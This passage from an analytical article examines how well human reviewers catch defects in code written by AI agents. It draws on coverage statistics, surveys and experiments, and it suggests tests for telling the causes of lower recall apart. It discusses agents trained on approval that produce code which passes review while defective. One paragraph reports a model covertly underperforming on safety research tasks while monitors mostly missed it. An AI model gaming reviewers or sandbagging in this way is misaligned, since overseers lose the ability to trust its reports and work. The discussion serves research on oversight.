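| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Visible human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the projects that had both kinds of diff, people took part in reviewing them about equally often. The 16% in the first column therefore seems to be low mostly because of which projects use agents, not because reviewers neglect agents' diffs. The figures also leave out anyone who read a diff and approved it without commenting.

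About 26% of human comments on agent diffs in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human diffs. Reviewers who spend the review directing an agent may be evaluating the code less. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that when people discussed specific lines, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds on agent code than on human code. The longer discussions might reflect closer scrutiny, or agents might just need more correcting. AI reviewers aren't an obvious substitute for human ones, since developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions.

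Low review coverage can matter more than any change in the defects. Suppose reviewers comment on 30% of all diffs and catch 70% of the defective ones among them. If defects are equally common in the other diffs and nobody reads those, reviewers catch only 21% of all defective diffs. A team that measured 70% recall on reviewed diffs could apply that figure only to reviewed diffs.

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If some uncertainty remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written diff, and 19% said they would block a human-written one. More of them counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code, and fewer counted test coverage. This would be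 a sensible response to agents trained on tests, if reviewers actually behave this way.

Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In the student experiment, the model trained on two easy tests also wrote more complex programs, so training may lower recall partly by making code more complex.

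### Telling the causes of lower recall apart

If a team finds that its reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in agent code than in human code, it can't conclude that training on approval was the cause. Recall can also fall because reviewers have too much to read or because they don't know an agent's typical mistakes.

To isolate the effect of optimization, the same reviewers would have to judge code from an agent trained on approval and from an otherwise identical agent without that training, at the same pace and without knowing which agent wrote what. The student experiment came close to this with short programs. No comparable result exists for maintainers reviewing real diffs.

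Review volume and reviewer attention also affect recall on human-written code. A team can test for these effects by giving reviewers similar diffs in a quiet week and a busy one, and can respond by limiting how much each person reviews. Shortening the queue would restore less recall on an optimized agent's code than the team's experience with human code would suggest. In the worked example, a long queue cut recall from 74% to 58% before any training on approval, but would cut it only from 35% to 28% after one round. The drop is smaller because tired reviewers mainly miss defects that are easy to catch, and few of those remain after training.

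Reviewers may also miss a defect because they have never seen its kind before. From years of reading colleagues' code, they learn to look for a forgotten leap year or a loop that stops one item early. An agent may instead leave part of a task undone, which someone searching for wrong lines can easily overlook. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes a model that did poor work on some research tasks without disclosing it, and monitors that mostly missed this. OpenAI has not established the cause, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家.

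If the agent stays the same and reviewers hear about each defect they missed, they should become familiar with its defects, and their recall should rise over the following months. If the developer keeps retraining the agent on what users accept, as Cursor does every few hours, the defects may change as fast as reviewers learn to recognize them. A team could check this by setting aside a sample of the agent's early defective diffs and mixing them, unlabelled, into later reviews. If reviewers get better at catching the old defects but not the new ones, the agent's defects have changed, though either retraining or harder tasks could be the cause.
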